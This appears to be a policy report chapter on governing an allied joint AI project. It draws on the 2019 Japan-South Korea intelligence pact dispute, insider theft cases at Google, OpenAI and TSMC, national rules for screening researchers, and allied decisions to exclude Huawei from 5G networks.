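Even allies that guard each other's secrets well may stop sharing them because of an unrelated quarrel. In August 2019 South Korea announced that it would end an intelligence pact with Japan, and changed course only six hours before the pact was due to expire. The dispute had begun over compensation for wartime forced labour and spread to trade. Neither government cited the other's handling of shared secrets as a reason.

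### What the pact requires

Japan and South Korea signed the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA) on 23 November 2016, after an earlier attempt had failed. *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information*, the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers defence information up to the level of Secret. Its handling rules, including originator control, are much the same as those in the British-American agreement of 1961. The pact covers electronic files and technology as well as documents, so it could apply to model weights that one defence ministry gave the other, unless they were top secret.

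Like other information security agreements, the pact obliges neither government to share anything. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming a fire-control radar, which guides weapons, at a Japanese patrol plane. South Korea denied it. The two sides needed to exchange radar frequency data to settle the matter, but Kim (2019) reported that the pact was proving useless for this.

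The pact runs for a year at a time and renews automatically unless one side gives written notice 90 days in advance.

Japan and South Korea could already share secrets through Washington under the *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement*, which the three countries' defence ministries signed in 2014. Either country gives a secret to the Pentagon, which marks it with an American classification and passes it to the other.

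| | 2014 arrangement | GSOMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Through the Pentagon | Directly between Japan and South Korea |
| Subject | North Korean nuclear and missile threats | Any defence information up to Secret |
| Legal force | Not legally binding | Binding |
| How to leave | Written notice, with no fixed period | Notice 90 days before the yearly renewal |
| Old secrets after an exit | Protected under each country's agreement with the United States | Protected under the pact itself |

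In an August 2019 talk, transcribed in CSIS's *The Importance of U.S.-Japan-Korea Trilateral Defense Cooperation*, Randall Schriver, then an American assistant secretary of defence, called the older route cumbersome. He pointed out that the direct pact also covers matters that don't involve the United States. If South Korea learned of a threat to a Japanese aircraft on an anti-piracy mission, for example, it could warn Japan directly.

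### What the two countries exchanged

Japan and South Korea first exchanged intelligence directly on 16 December 2016, about North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, The Japan Times (2016) reported. By October 2019 they had made 29 exchanges, or about one every five weeks, according to Yang, a South Korean military reporter. They had made 17 in about two years under the 2014 arrangement, or one every six weeks, so the direct pact hardly increased the pace.

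These counts are a poor measure of the information's value. Shin Beom-chul (2019), of the Asan Institute in Seoul, describes a North Korean long-range missile that flew beyond the reach of South Korean radar in 2017. Japan reportedly saw the warhead break up on the way down, which suggested that North Korea could not yet bring one safely back through the atmosphere. South Korea also relied on Japan for data on the final phase of flight of shorter-range missiles that North Korea tested in 2019.

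Some South Koreans asked why they needed to know how a missile fell into the sea. Shin, who wanted to keep the pact, answered that defenders need the whole flight path of a test to stop a similar missile aimed at South Korea. Japan also supplied satellite data, according to South Korea's defence ministry. In return, Japan received information of roughly equal value.

If the pact had ended, most of this could have continued through the Pentagon, but more slowly. The two countries would have lost a legal way to share anything unrelated to North Korea, or anything they preferred not to show Washington. The loss of speed is harder to judge, because the pact allowed them to share quickly but didn't give them the equipment to do so. North Korean missiles can reach either country within minutes, but Yang reported in late 2022 that Japan and South Korea still had no system for sharing warnings with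 each other in real time. Defense News (2019) reported that their missile-defence ships couldn't exchange targeting data either, because they used different encryption.

### From a court ruling to a notice of exit

In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during Japan's colonial rule (1910–1945). The Japanese government replied that the two countries had settled such claims when they established diplomatic relations in 1965. In *The Real Issue Between Japan and Korea Is Trust*, Japan's foreign minister, Kono (2019), wrote that the main issue was whether South Korea would keep the promises it made in 1965. The South Korean court had held that the settlement did not cover these claims, and President Moon Jae-in's government said it had to respect the courts.

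On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and display screens. Its trade ministry, METI, said that export controls depend on trust between countries, and that this trust had suffered. METI still allowed exports under individual licences, and dates the first to 8 August.

Japan's chief government spokesman, Yoshihide Suga, cited national security but also complained that talks around the G20 summit in Osaka had brought no satisfactory solutions (Associated Press, 2019). That complaint made it harder to present the controls as purely technical. On 2 August, Japan decided to remove South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners, effective 28 August (EY, *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea*, 2019).

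South Korea announced on 22 August that it would end the pact. Kim You-geun, a deputy head of its National Security Office, said Japan had caused a "grave change" in security cooperation by removing South Korea from the list without clear evidence, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls out of intel-sharing pact amid spat with Japan*. South Korea could reasonably question sharing military secrets with a country that did not trust it with industrial chemicals.

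Kono summoned the South Korean ambassador that night. In an official statement, *Regarding the Decision by the Government of the Republic of Korea* (Kono, 2019), he said that the pact and the export controls were issues "of totally different nature" and that South Korea had misjudged the security situation in the region. Seoul sent its formal notice the next day, one day before the deadline.

### American pressure and the reversal

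Schriver said the United States had discussed the pact with South Korea but had no warning of the decision. American officials then criticised it in unusually blunt terms. The Korea Post reported that the State Department spoke of a "serious misapprehension" of the region's security problems, a phrase close to Japan's wording. Washington also argued that the exit would increase the risk to American troops, 28,500 of whom were in South Korea.

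Some of the resistance to ending the pact came from inside the South Korean government. The defence minister, Jeong Kyeong-doo, told parliament in September that North Korea, China or Russia would welcome its end, according to The Korea Times' *Internal discord deepens over GSOMIA nullification* (2019). On 15 November the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, appearing with Jeong in Seoul, said that only Pyongyang and Beijing would benefit from its end (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019).

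On 22 November, after a meeting that Moon attended, South Korea suspended its notice to end the pact but kept the right to end it at any time. It also paused its World Trade Organization complaint about the export controls. *S. Korea conditionally extends military pact with Japan* (Do, 2019) quotes a presidential aide who said that Japan had to put South Korea back on the trusted list and that Seoul would not wait too long.

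American pressure probably mattered a great deal. Some experts in Seoul thought it was crucial, and Carnegie Endowment (2019) also described the decision as partly a response to it. But South Korea also got something from Japan, an agreement to hold talks on export controls. The two governments met in December 2019 and March 2020.

Those talks did not settle the dispute, and South Korea waited 40 months for a breakthrough. It came under a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, who returned to the original quarrel over forced labour. On 6 March 2023 his government announced that a South Korean foundation would compensate the forced labourers with voluntary donations from South Korean companies. Victims had wanted the Japanese companies to pay and apologise, according to Pacific Forum (2023).

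Ten days later Yoon met Japan's prime minister in Tokyo. Japan agreed to lift its restrictions on the three materials, and South Korea agreed to withdraw its trade complaint. On 21 March South Korea withdrew both its 2019 notice and the note suspending it, according to Asia Economy's *Complete Normalization of 'Korea-Japan GSOMIA'... All Public Notices from Moon Era Withdrawn*. The Japan Times' *Why Kishida and Yoon moved to improve frosty bilateral ties* reported that Washington had acted as a go-between for months before the summit.

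### Relations in 2026

Japan and South Korea now cooperate much more closely, though old disputes still interrupt them. In June 2026 Shinjiro Koizumi became the first Japanese defence minister in 11 years to visit South Korea for bilateral talks. The two sides agreed to keep discussing cooperation on advanced technology, including AI, according to *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (Park, 2026).

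Their joint statement did not mention a pact on sharing military supplies, which Japan wants. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, had said there was a practical need for one but Koreans would find it emotionally difficult to accept. The previous November, Japan had refused to refuel South Korean display aircraft because they had trained near Dokdo, islets that both countries claim.

In September, Koizumi stayed away from a defence forum in Seoul after visiting a Tokyo shrine that many see as a symbol of Japanese imperialism. His deputy went instead, and both sides reaffirmed their cooperation with the United States, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026). The two defence ministers spoke by phone a week later.

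South Korea, the United States and Japan also share information through a standing channel whenever North Korea launches ballistic missiles, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, Japan share information, discuss response to NK missile launch* (2026). Their diplomats consulted after launches in August and again on 30 October. Their foreign ministers met in Atlanta the same day and agreed to cooperate on Arctic and Pacific shipping safety, according to Korea Pro's *US, South Korea and Japan widen economic ties as nuclear plans advance* (2026).

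In August, the most visible strain was between Washington and Seoul. President Trump had reduced military exercises with South Korea and criticised it for not helping the United States fight Iran, and Koizumi responded by calling three-way cooperation critical, according to CNA's *Japan defence minister says US, South Korea cooperation 'critical' for security* (2026).

### Could a joint AI project survive such a quarrel?

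A joint AI project would be exposed to quarrels of this kind, and trade disputes could damage it directly. The materials Japan restricted in 2019 are used to make chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI data centres use. A partner could therefore hurt the project through trade restrictions while leaving its governing agreement in place.

More members also means more pairs that could quarrel. Leicht's proposed coalition would have six members if Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, counting the European Union as one, and six members form 15 pairs. If each pair independently had a 2% chance of a serious quarrel each year, the chance of at least one within five years would be 1 − 0.98⁷⁵, or about 78%. The 2% is illustrative, and a quarrel between two members would not necessarily end the project.

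The events of 2019 can also be read more hopefully, because the pact never lapsed. The notice period gave diplomats three months to save it, and suspending its notice to withdraw let South Korea step back without admitting defeat. Exchanges continued afterwards, including 11 in roughly the first six months of Yoon's presidency, before the pact was formally restored. That was about twice the earlier monthly rate, although North Korea was also carrying out far more tests and other provocations. The right to leave may have helped the pact last, since South Korea could bargain by threatening to exit without actually doing so.

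But the pact survived with help from the United States, which had troops in both countries, alliances with both and its own reasons to keep them working together. A coalition of middle powers might not have that help. Without the United States, other members could mediate, but none could put comparable pressure on a partner that wanted to leave. Including the United States would restore that pressure, but Washington could also start a dispute itself.

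Threatening to leave the pact also carried little risk, because Japan and South Korea exchanged information under it only every few weeks and could still share intelligence through the Pentagon. Five Eyes agencies depend on one another every day, and New Zealand's agencies kept working with their partners while their governments quarrelled. In South Korea, however, the president's office overrode a defence minister who wanted to keep the pact. A joint AI project might be harder to leave if its members had put large sums into it and relied on its models, but a threat to leave would then do more harm.

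### What a departing member could keep

GSOMIA requires both sides to keep protecting secrets already shared after the pact ends. A recipient must return or destroy secrets it no longer needs, and the pact lists burning, shredding and pulping as ways to destroy documents. An agreement on model weights could easily include the same duties, but compliance would be almost impossible to check. Inspectors could watch a member shred every drive on an agreed list, but they could not prove that no other copy existed. Even a member acting in good faith might overlook a backup.

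The pact's inspection rules would not solve this. Security staff can visit a site only if both governments consent, as under the agreement between Canada and Japan, and a government hiding a copy would not agree to a visit to the site that held it.

The notice period that helped diplomats in 2019 could make this problem worse. A member that had announced its departure would have 90 days to copy the weights, train a smaller model on the shared models' answers or move staff to a national project. If its partners had no duty to share, as under GSOMIA, they could immediately stop sending new models. By the end of the 90 days, the best model the departing member had received would be at least three months old, and downloadable models might have caught up with it, except perhaps in cybersecurity.

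A departing member would have some reasons to keep protecting shared secrets. Its former partners would still hold its own secrets, and it might want to rejoin, as South Korea in effect did. Under the 2014 arrangement, South Korea's duty to protect old secrets would also rest on its separate agreement with the United States, which it would be unlikely to break over a quarrel with Japan. A coalition could similarly have each member sign a protection agreement with every other member, so that the duty to protect secrets would continue after a member left. The exit terms would still have to assume that a departing member might keep any weights it had held.

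## How can a joint project guard against spies without losing its researchers?

Even if every member government kept its promises, one employee could pass a joint project's secrets to a competitor or a foreign state. In the best-documented court cases involving AI and chip companies, insiders targeted know-how rather than model weights.

### Cases at AI and chip companies

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to the original indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded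 them, which helped him avoid detection. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded another company and told investors it could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not proved, as the charge requires, that Ding meant to benefit a foreign government or knew the theft would do so (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood, and Miller (2026)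 reported a sentence of one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

The judge called a former Google engineer's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet the uploads continued for about a year at Google, which has far more security staff than most allied research centres.

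On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own models to help identify who had planted it. According to the FBI, a newly installed camera then filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi national, checking behind the television. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and the case is still undecided. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

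Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 and that prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage. Prosecutors do claim that the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked the journey, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language report that relays The Wall Street Journal. The defence replied that the member of the military was a relative by marriage.

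In November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that, according to the defence, prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he had stolen trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that no one should assume their investigation was complete.

In Taiwan, secrets went to a supplier from a friendly country. Chen Li-ming left the chipmaker TSMC for the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to TSMC. From 2023 to 2025, Chen asked former colleagues for details of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process, hoping to help the new employer win orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). The colleagues opened files on their work laptops and Chen photographed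 the screens. Another engineer, who was not authorized to use the database, borrowed the login of a colleague who did not know what it was for (香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026)).

TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them in July 2025. Chen was sentenced to ten years in prison and the three other engineers to between two and six years. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's unit NT$150 million (about US$4.7 million). The unit could have the fine suspended by paying the same amount in compensation to TSMC and the treasury. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last appeals in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the secrets had reached third parties.

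Limits on outgoing data do not stop someone from photographing a screen, but a model's weights are too large to steal that way. At 5,000 characters a picture, a one-terabyte file would take 200 million photographs. A project can therefore protect its weights mainly by controlling the few people who can move large files, though this would do little to protect its know-how.

### How governments screen researchers

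Research security rules screen funding, partners and staff to keep research from reaching hostile states. Allied governments base these rules on different criteria, including a person's nationality, current employer and sources of income.

American funding rules concentrate on disclosure. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, requires researchers who seek federal money to declare their foreign jobs, funding and membership of talent recruitment programmes. Universities and institutes that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research support must also run a research security programme. A 2022 law bars members of "malign" recruitment programmes linked to countries such as China and Russia from federal research funding. In late 2025 the National Science Foundation began requiring researchers to take security training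 before applying for grants.

Under American export rules, a company in California that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer may need a licence, because this counts as an export to the engineer's country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, and so is research intended for publication. A joint project that kept its methods secret could not use the publication exemption, which protects most university laboratories.

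The United States also screens visa applicants. A 2020 proclamation denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to institutions that support China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes. The State Department refused 1,964 visas on this ground in fiscal 2021. Policy has since been hard to predict. In May 2025 the department promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

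Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) also screens people by nationality. Many foreigners need a certificate before they can study or research sensitive subjects, but citizens of the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several other countries do not. The Guardian reported in 2023 that officials had refused 1,104 people in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Part of the rise must come from the scheme's expansion, because the government added subjects in 2020 and extended it in 2021 to cover researchers as well as students. Since July 2025 Britain has also required people and organisations to register many activities they carry out under the direction of the Russian or Iranian state.

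Canada screens researchers by their current affiliations. Since May 2024, its federal funding agencies have refused grants for sensitive research, including some AI research, if anyone on the project works for or receives support from an organisation on a government list. The first list had 103 organisations, most of them in China and the rest in Iran and Russia. A researcher of any nationality can become eligible by ending the connection.

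Japan's export rules focus on foreign influence over the people who receive technology. Foreigners who work for an employer in Japan count as residents, and the employer can normally share technology with them without a licence. But since May 2022 it may need a licence if the person, Japanese or foreign, also works for a foreign organisation, follows instructions from a foreign government or receives at least a quarter of their income from one.

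South Korea tries to stop its own experts from taking technology abroad. Companies that hold the most strategic technologies can ask key staff to agree not to join foreign competitors. In July 2025 the maximum fine for leaking national core technology abroad rose from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that the person intended the technology to be used abroad, only that they knew it would be.

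The European Union has no common screening system. In a non-binding recommendation of May 2024, its governments agreed to help universities assess the risks of each partnership. It names no hostile countries and warns against discrimination, so members can adopt quite different rules.

These differences can lead to opposite decisions about the same people. Suppose a joint project wants to hire two researchers. One is a Chinese citizen and permanent resident of Canada who studied at Beihang University in Beijing but cut all ties with it years ago. The other is a Japanese citizen who still has a paid part-time post at Beihang, which is on Canada's list.

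| Rule | Chinese citizen, former Beihang student | Japanese citizen with a Beihang post |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian grants for sensitive research | Eligible | Ineligible until the post ends |
| British ATAS certificate | Has to apply and may get a refusal | Exempt |
| American student and exchange visas | Probably ineligible under the 2020 proclamation | Outside the proclamation |
| American deemed exports of civilian technology | Counts as Canadian | Counts as Japanese |
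| Japanese export rules for staff in Japan | Normally no licence | Employer may need a licence |

Even the two sets of American rules classify the first researcher differently. The Commerce Department's rules for civilian technology use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so the researcher counts as Canadian. The State Department's rules for military technology count every citizenship the person has ever held, so the same researcher would count as Chinese even after becoming a Canadian citizen. If a joint project applied every member's rules to every post, it could not hire either researcher for work that moved between the countries.

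### What strict screening costs

Frontier AI depends heavily on immigrants. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the American research group MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace, and published papers leave out much of the secret work at frontier developers. But the New York Times reported a similar pattern when Meta announced a new AI laboratory in 2025. All 11 researchers Meta named were immigrants, and seven were born in China.

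The best evidence on what happens when such people feel unwelcome comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which also covers theft of trade secrets. Many of the cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding.

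*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% planned to avoid applying for more. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not go.

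The same researchers therefore tracked the addresses scientists gave on their papers. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who left American institutions for foreign ones rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the increase accelerated after 2018. The share going to China rose from 48% to 67%. The data show that scientists left, but not why, because the pandemic, American visa policy and better-funded Chinese universities all fall in the same period.

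Two other studies used comparison groups. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 113,000 American scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and those who started one became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Both groups became more likely to move to another English-speaking country, so Britain, Canada and Australia gained some of the people the United States lost.

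The evidence on established AI researchers is more encouraging. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. High pay and access to computing power may have kept them there despite the hostility. A joint project that paid less and had fewer chips could not count on keeping as many of its researchers.

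Allies are now competing for researchers whom the United States discourages. In 2025, the European Union promised €500 million to attract foreign scientists, and Canada announced C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. If these governments joined an American-led project and had to adopt American screening, they would lose part of their advantage in recruiting.

### Screening by nationality or by conduct

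The argument for nationality rules is that some governments have unusual power over their citizens. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and officials can pressure their relatives in China, so even a loyal employee might give in. Vetting could miss this because the pressure may begin years after hiring. Warning signs in someone's behaviour can also appear too late, since a person stealing a model's weights would need to copy them only once. Ding had uploaded the files long before Google acted.

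In a hypothetical project of 1,000 researchers, 300 are citizens of a hostile state. If one in 1,000 of those citizens would steal secrets, compared with one in 10,000 of the other researchers, the expected number of thieves is 0.37. Replacing the 300 with people from other countries would reduce it to 0.1, but the project would lose 300 researchers, nearly all of them honest, and might not find equally good replacements. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

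Supporters of screening by conduct can point out that an intelligence service would respond to such a ban by recruiting other people. Jeffrey Delisle, who sold allied secrets to Russia, was Canadian, and the engineers in the TSMC case passed their Taiwanese employer's secrets to a colleague. Citizens of friendly states also steal secrets. An Israeli working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal chip design data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. Friendly states also recruit insiders. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* alleges that people inside Twitter passed users' private information to officials of Saudi Arabia, an American partner.

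Conduct also gave useful warnings in some of these cases. Ding was running another company while working for Google, and Alfozan allegedly visited the area around a room that he had no authority to enter. Access logs, rules on second jobs and limits on what each employee can open apply to everybody, so they would work as well against a Canadian or American thief as against a Chinese one. But researchers dislike constant monitoring, and disclosure rules work poorly against people who lie.

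A nationality rule and screening by conduct suit different posts. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 posts let someone copy the weights, and citizens of the hostile state held 30% of those 50 and 30% of the posts overall. A nationality rule for the 50 posts would move 15 people to other work, while a general ban would dismiss 300 people and reduce the risk to the weights by the same proportion. The case for screening by conduct is much stronger for the other 950 posts, where a thief could take only part of the know-how. Excluding a whole nationality from them would lose the project too many good researchers, and the project could limit the damage from any one person by dividing up the work.

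Even the narrow rule would need agreement on which states are hostile. Members could easily agree on Russia but would probably argue about Saudi Arabia. Some would also want to exempt people who left China as children or have since changed citizenship, but the American rules for military technology make no such distinction.

### Who investigates a suspect?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how badly a joint project can handle spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, worked at Los Alamos on the British team and passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. The Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable. In 1949 American codebreakers found evidence against him in old Soviet messages and told Britain. Neither country wanted to reveal in court that it could read the messages, so British investigators had to persuade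 Fuchs to confess. He did so in January 1950, and his arrest helped end talks on restoring nuclear cooperation between the two countries.

Theodore Hall, an American physicist, also spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos and appeared in the same messages. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he did not confess and never faced trial.

Sharing suspicions with partners can also warn the spy. Kim Philby, who represented British intelligence in Washington, was secretly working for the Soviet Union. Through his job he learned that investigators were closing in on Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and fellow spy, and Maclean escaped to Moscow in 1951. An intelligence service that suspected someone in a joint AI project would have to consider whether its partners could keep the suspicion secret.

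Existing agreements do not settle whether a government must tell its partners about a suspected spy. The agreement between Canada and Japan requires each side to report losses, but it does not clearly require either to report a suspect before anything has gone missing. A government might stay quiet to protect a source, to avoid embarrassment or because its evidence was weak. If it did, its partners would keep giving the suspect access.

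A joint project could let members act on suspicions without fully disclosing their evidence. Each member could suspend any employee's access for 30 days without giving reasons, while the employee kept their pay and the host country investigated. To extend the suspension, the member would have to show its evidence to a small panel of cleared officials from at least two other members. Without such a limit, a government could use vague suspicions to remove a rival's best researchers.

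The host country's police would normally lead the investigation, because foreign agents have no power to search or arrest people there. The host country's employment law would apply too. An American developer could install a monitoring system almost at will in the United States, but at a German site with a works council, those elected employee representatives would have to agree to it. Germany's constitution generally forbids extraditing German citizens to countries outside the EU, so if a German engineer stole secrets in Canada and flew home, Canada would have to rely on German prosecutors.

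Punishments also differ widely. Ding received about a year in prison and Chen ten years, while a Dutch court gave three years to a former employee of the chip companies ASML and NXP for sharing technology with a contact in Russia (Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025)). The American espionage charge that failed against Ding makes no exception for allied governments, so an engineer who took American trade secrets for a partner's ministry could face it. But many laws on state secrets protect only the prosecuting country's own secrets, and might not cover a model that six governments owned together.

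The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, offers a partial answer to this. It requires Euratom's officials and others who handle its secrets to keep them. Each member state must treat a breach as an offence against its own protected secrets, and must prosecute an offender within its jurisdiction if another member state concerned asks it to. A similar clause would let any member of an AI project prosecute a thief it could catch. But it would work only if the intelligence services were willing to present their evidence in court, and the case against Hall failed because they were not.

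## What did the exclusion of Huawei from 5G networks show?

Some companies can alter the equipment they supply to a project for years after selling it, and screening the project's staff does not address that risk. American allies faced this problem when they built 5G mobile networks. Huawei, a Chinese company, was the world's largest maker of network equipment and already supplied many of their mobile operators. Most of these allies restricted Huawei, but they took years to do so and are still removing its equipment.

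### The security argument

A mobile network has a core, which identifies customers and directs their calls and data, and an access network of masts and base stations that exchange signals with phones. Both run on software that the manufacturer keeps updating. Operators need the updates to fix security flaws, but they can't check every line of code. A manufacturer could therefore sell harmless equipment that passes every test, then use an update to add a way to spy on the network or switch it off.

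China's 2017 intelligence law gave governments a reason to fear that China could force Huawei to help its intelligence services. The law requires companies as well as citizens to help state intelligence, and a Chinese company has no independent court in which to fight such a demand.

Huawei has repeatedly denied that it is a security risk, according to the IET's *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September*. BusinessLIVE's *BT Group stops using Huawei in network operations* (2018) reports that Huawei says Beijing has no influence over its operations. Lawyers hired by the company also argued that Chinese law does not allow the state to order manufacturers to plant back doors. No government has published proof that Huawei spied through its equipment on China's orders. But the governments that excluded it were mainly worried about what China could make it do in future, which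 a clean record could not rule out.

### What Britain learned from testing

Britain tried to manage the risk by inspecting the equipment. In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. Huawei owned the centre, but British intelligence directed its work, and its staff needed Developed Vetting security clearance. They reported flaws to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases, including one in 2019, they delayed giving Huawei the full details so that British operators could protect themselves first.

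The HCSEC Oversight Board, made up of officials, operators and Huawei executives, judged the results each year. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board was satisfied that the centre had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security, but for 2017–18 it could give "only limited assurance" of this. Its *Annual Report 2020*, which covers 2019, describes what had gone wrong.

Analysts had difficulty matching the code they inspected to the programs running in British networks. To do this, they had to build a program from the inspected code and compare it with the one Huawei had delivered. They had managed this for eight product builds by the end of 2019, but each was a special project rather than a routine result of how Huawei made its software. Britain's four mobile operators also used five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the centre, which had 39 staff, had to examine the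 same product several times.

The analysts found basic programming errors, some of them serious. When Huawei fixed one set of critical flaws, it introduced another major problem. Many circuit boards ran an operating system that no longer had mainstream support, and Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of these boards by December 2019.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. But an accidental flaw can be as useful to a spy as a deliberate one, and Chinese hackers could exploit it without Huawei's help. At the time, the NCSC still thought inspection was the best way to manage the risk, and it took the discovery of so many flaws as a sign that the inspections were working.

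The next annual report found no overall improvement during 2020. In response, Huawei pointed to the report's praise for "sustained progress" on earlier problems, according to Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that Britain has since closed the oversight board, although Huawei equipment remains in British networks.

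### Different decisions from similar evidence

| Country | Decision | Equipment already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, August 2018 | No 5G equipment from suppliers likely to be under a foreign government's direction | 4G equipment could stay |
| Japan, December 2018 | Government buyers must consider security risks; the rules name no company | No general order to remove it |
| Britain, January 2020 | None in the core, and at most 35% of the access network | Operators had to reduce it to the cap |
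| Britain, July 2020 | No purchases of new 5G equipment after the end of 2020 | Out of 5G networks by the end of 2027 |
| Canada, May 2022 | No new 4G or 5G equipment from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese company | 5G out by June 2024, 4G by the end of 2027 |
| Germany, July 2024 | Agreement with operators covering Huawei and ZTE | Out of the 5G core by the end of 2026 and out of critical management software by the end of 2029; antennas can stay |

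Australia and Britain belong to Five Eyes and presumably saw much the same intelligence, yet they disagreed about whether keeping Huawei out of the core of a 5G network would contain the risk. Britain thought it would, but Australia argued that 5G blurs the line between a network's core and its edge, as Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G* explains. Britain's decision influenced other European governments, which reasoned, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, that if Washington's closest intelligence partner could manage the risk, they could also find a compromise.

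Some mobile operators acted before their governments did. Japan's main operators left Huawei out of their 5G networks without a formal ban, and two of Canada's largest operators chose other 5G suppliers in 2020. The bill that would have given legal force to Canada's deadlines for removing Huawei equipment lapsed in January 2025.

Canada also had a particular reason to hesitate. In December 2018 it arrested Huawei's finance chief at the request of the United States, and days later China detained two Canadians. China released them in September 2021, and Canada announced its ban eight months later. An ally that acts against a Chinese supplier may suffer most of the retaliation, even when acting at the request of the United States.

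### Did American threats work?

In February 2019 Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, said that the United States would not be able to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in critical systems. The American ambassador in Berlin sent Germany a similar warning the next month. Britain nevertheless admitted Huawei in January 2020. Pompeo visited London within days and said that the intelligence relationship would continue.

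There is no public evidence that the United States then reduced what it shared with Britain because of Huawei. The same is true of Canada, which put off its decision for two more years, and Germany, which still allows Huawei antennas. A secret reduction is possible, but sharing less within Five Eyes would also have damaged the United States' own intelligence.

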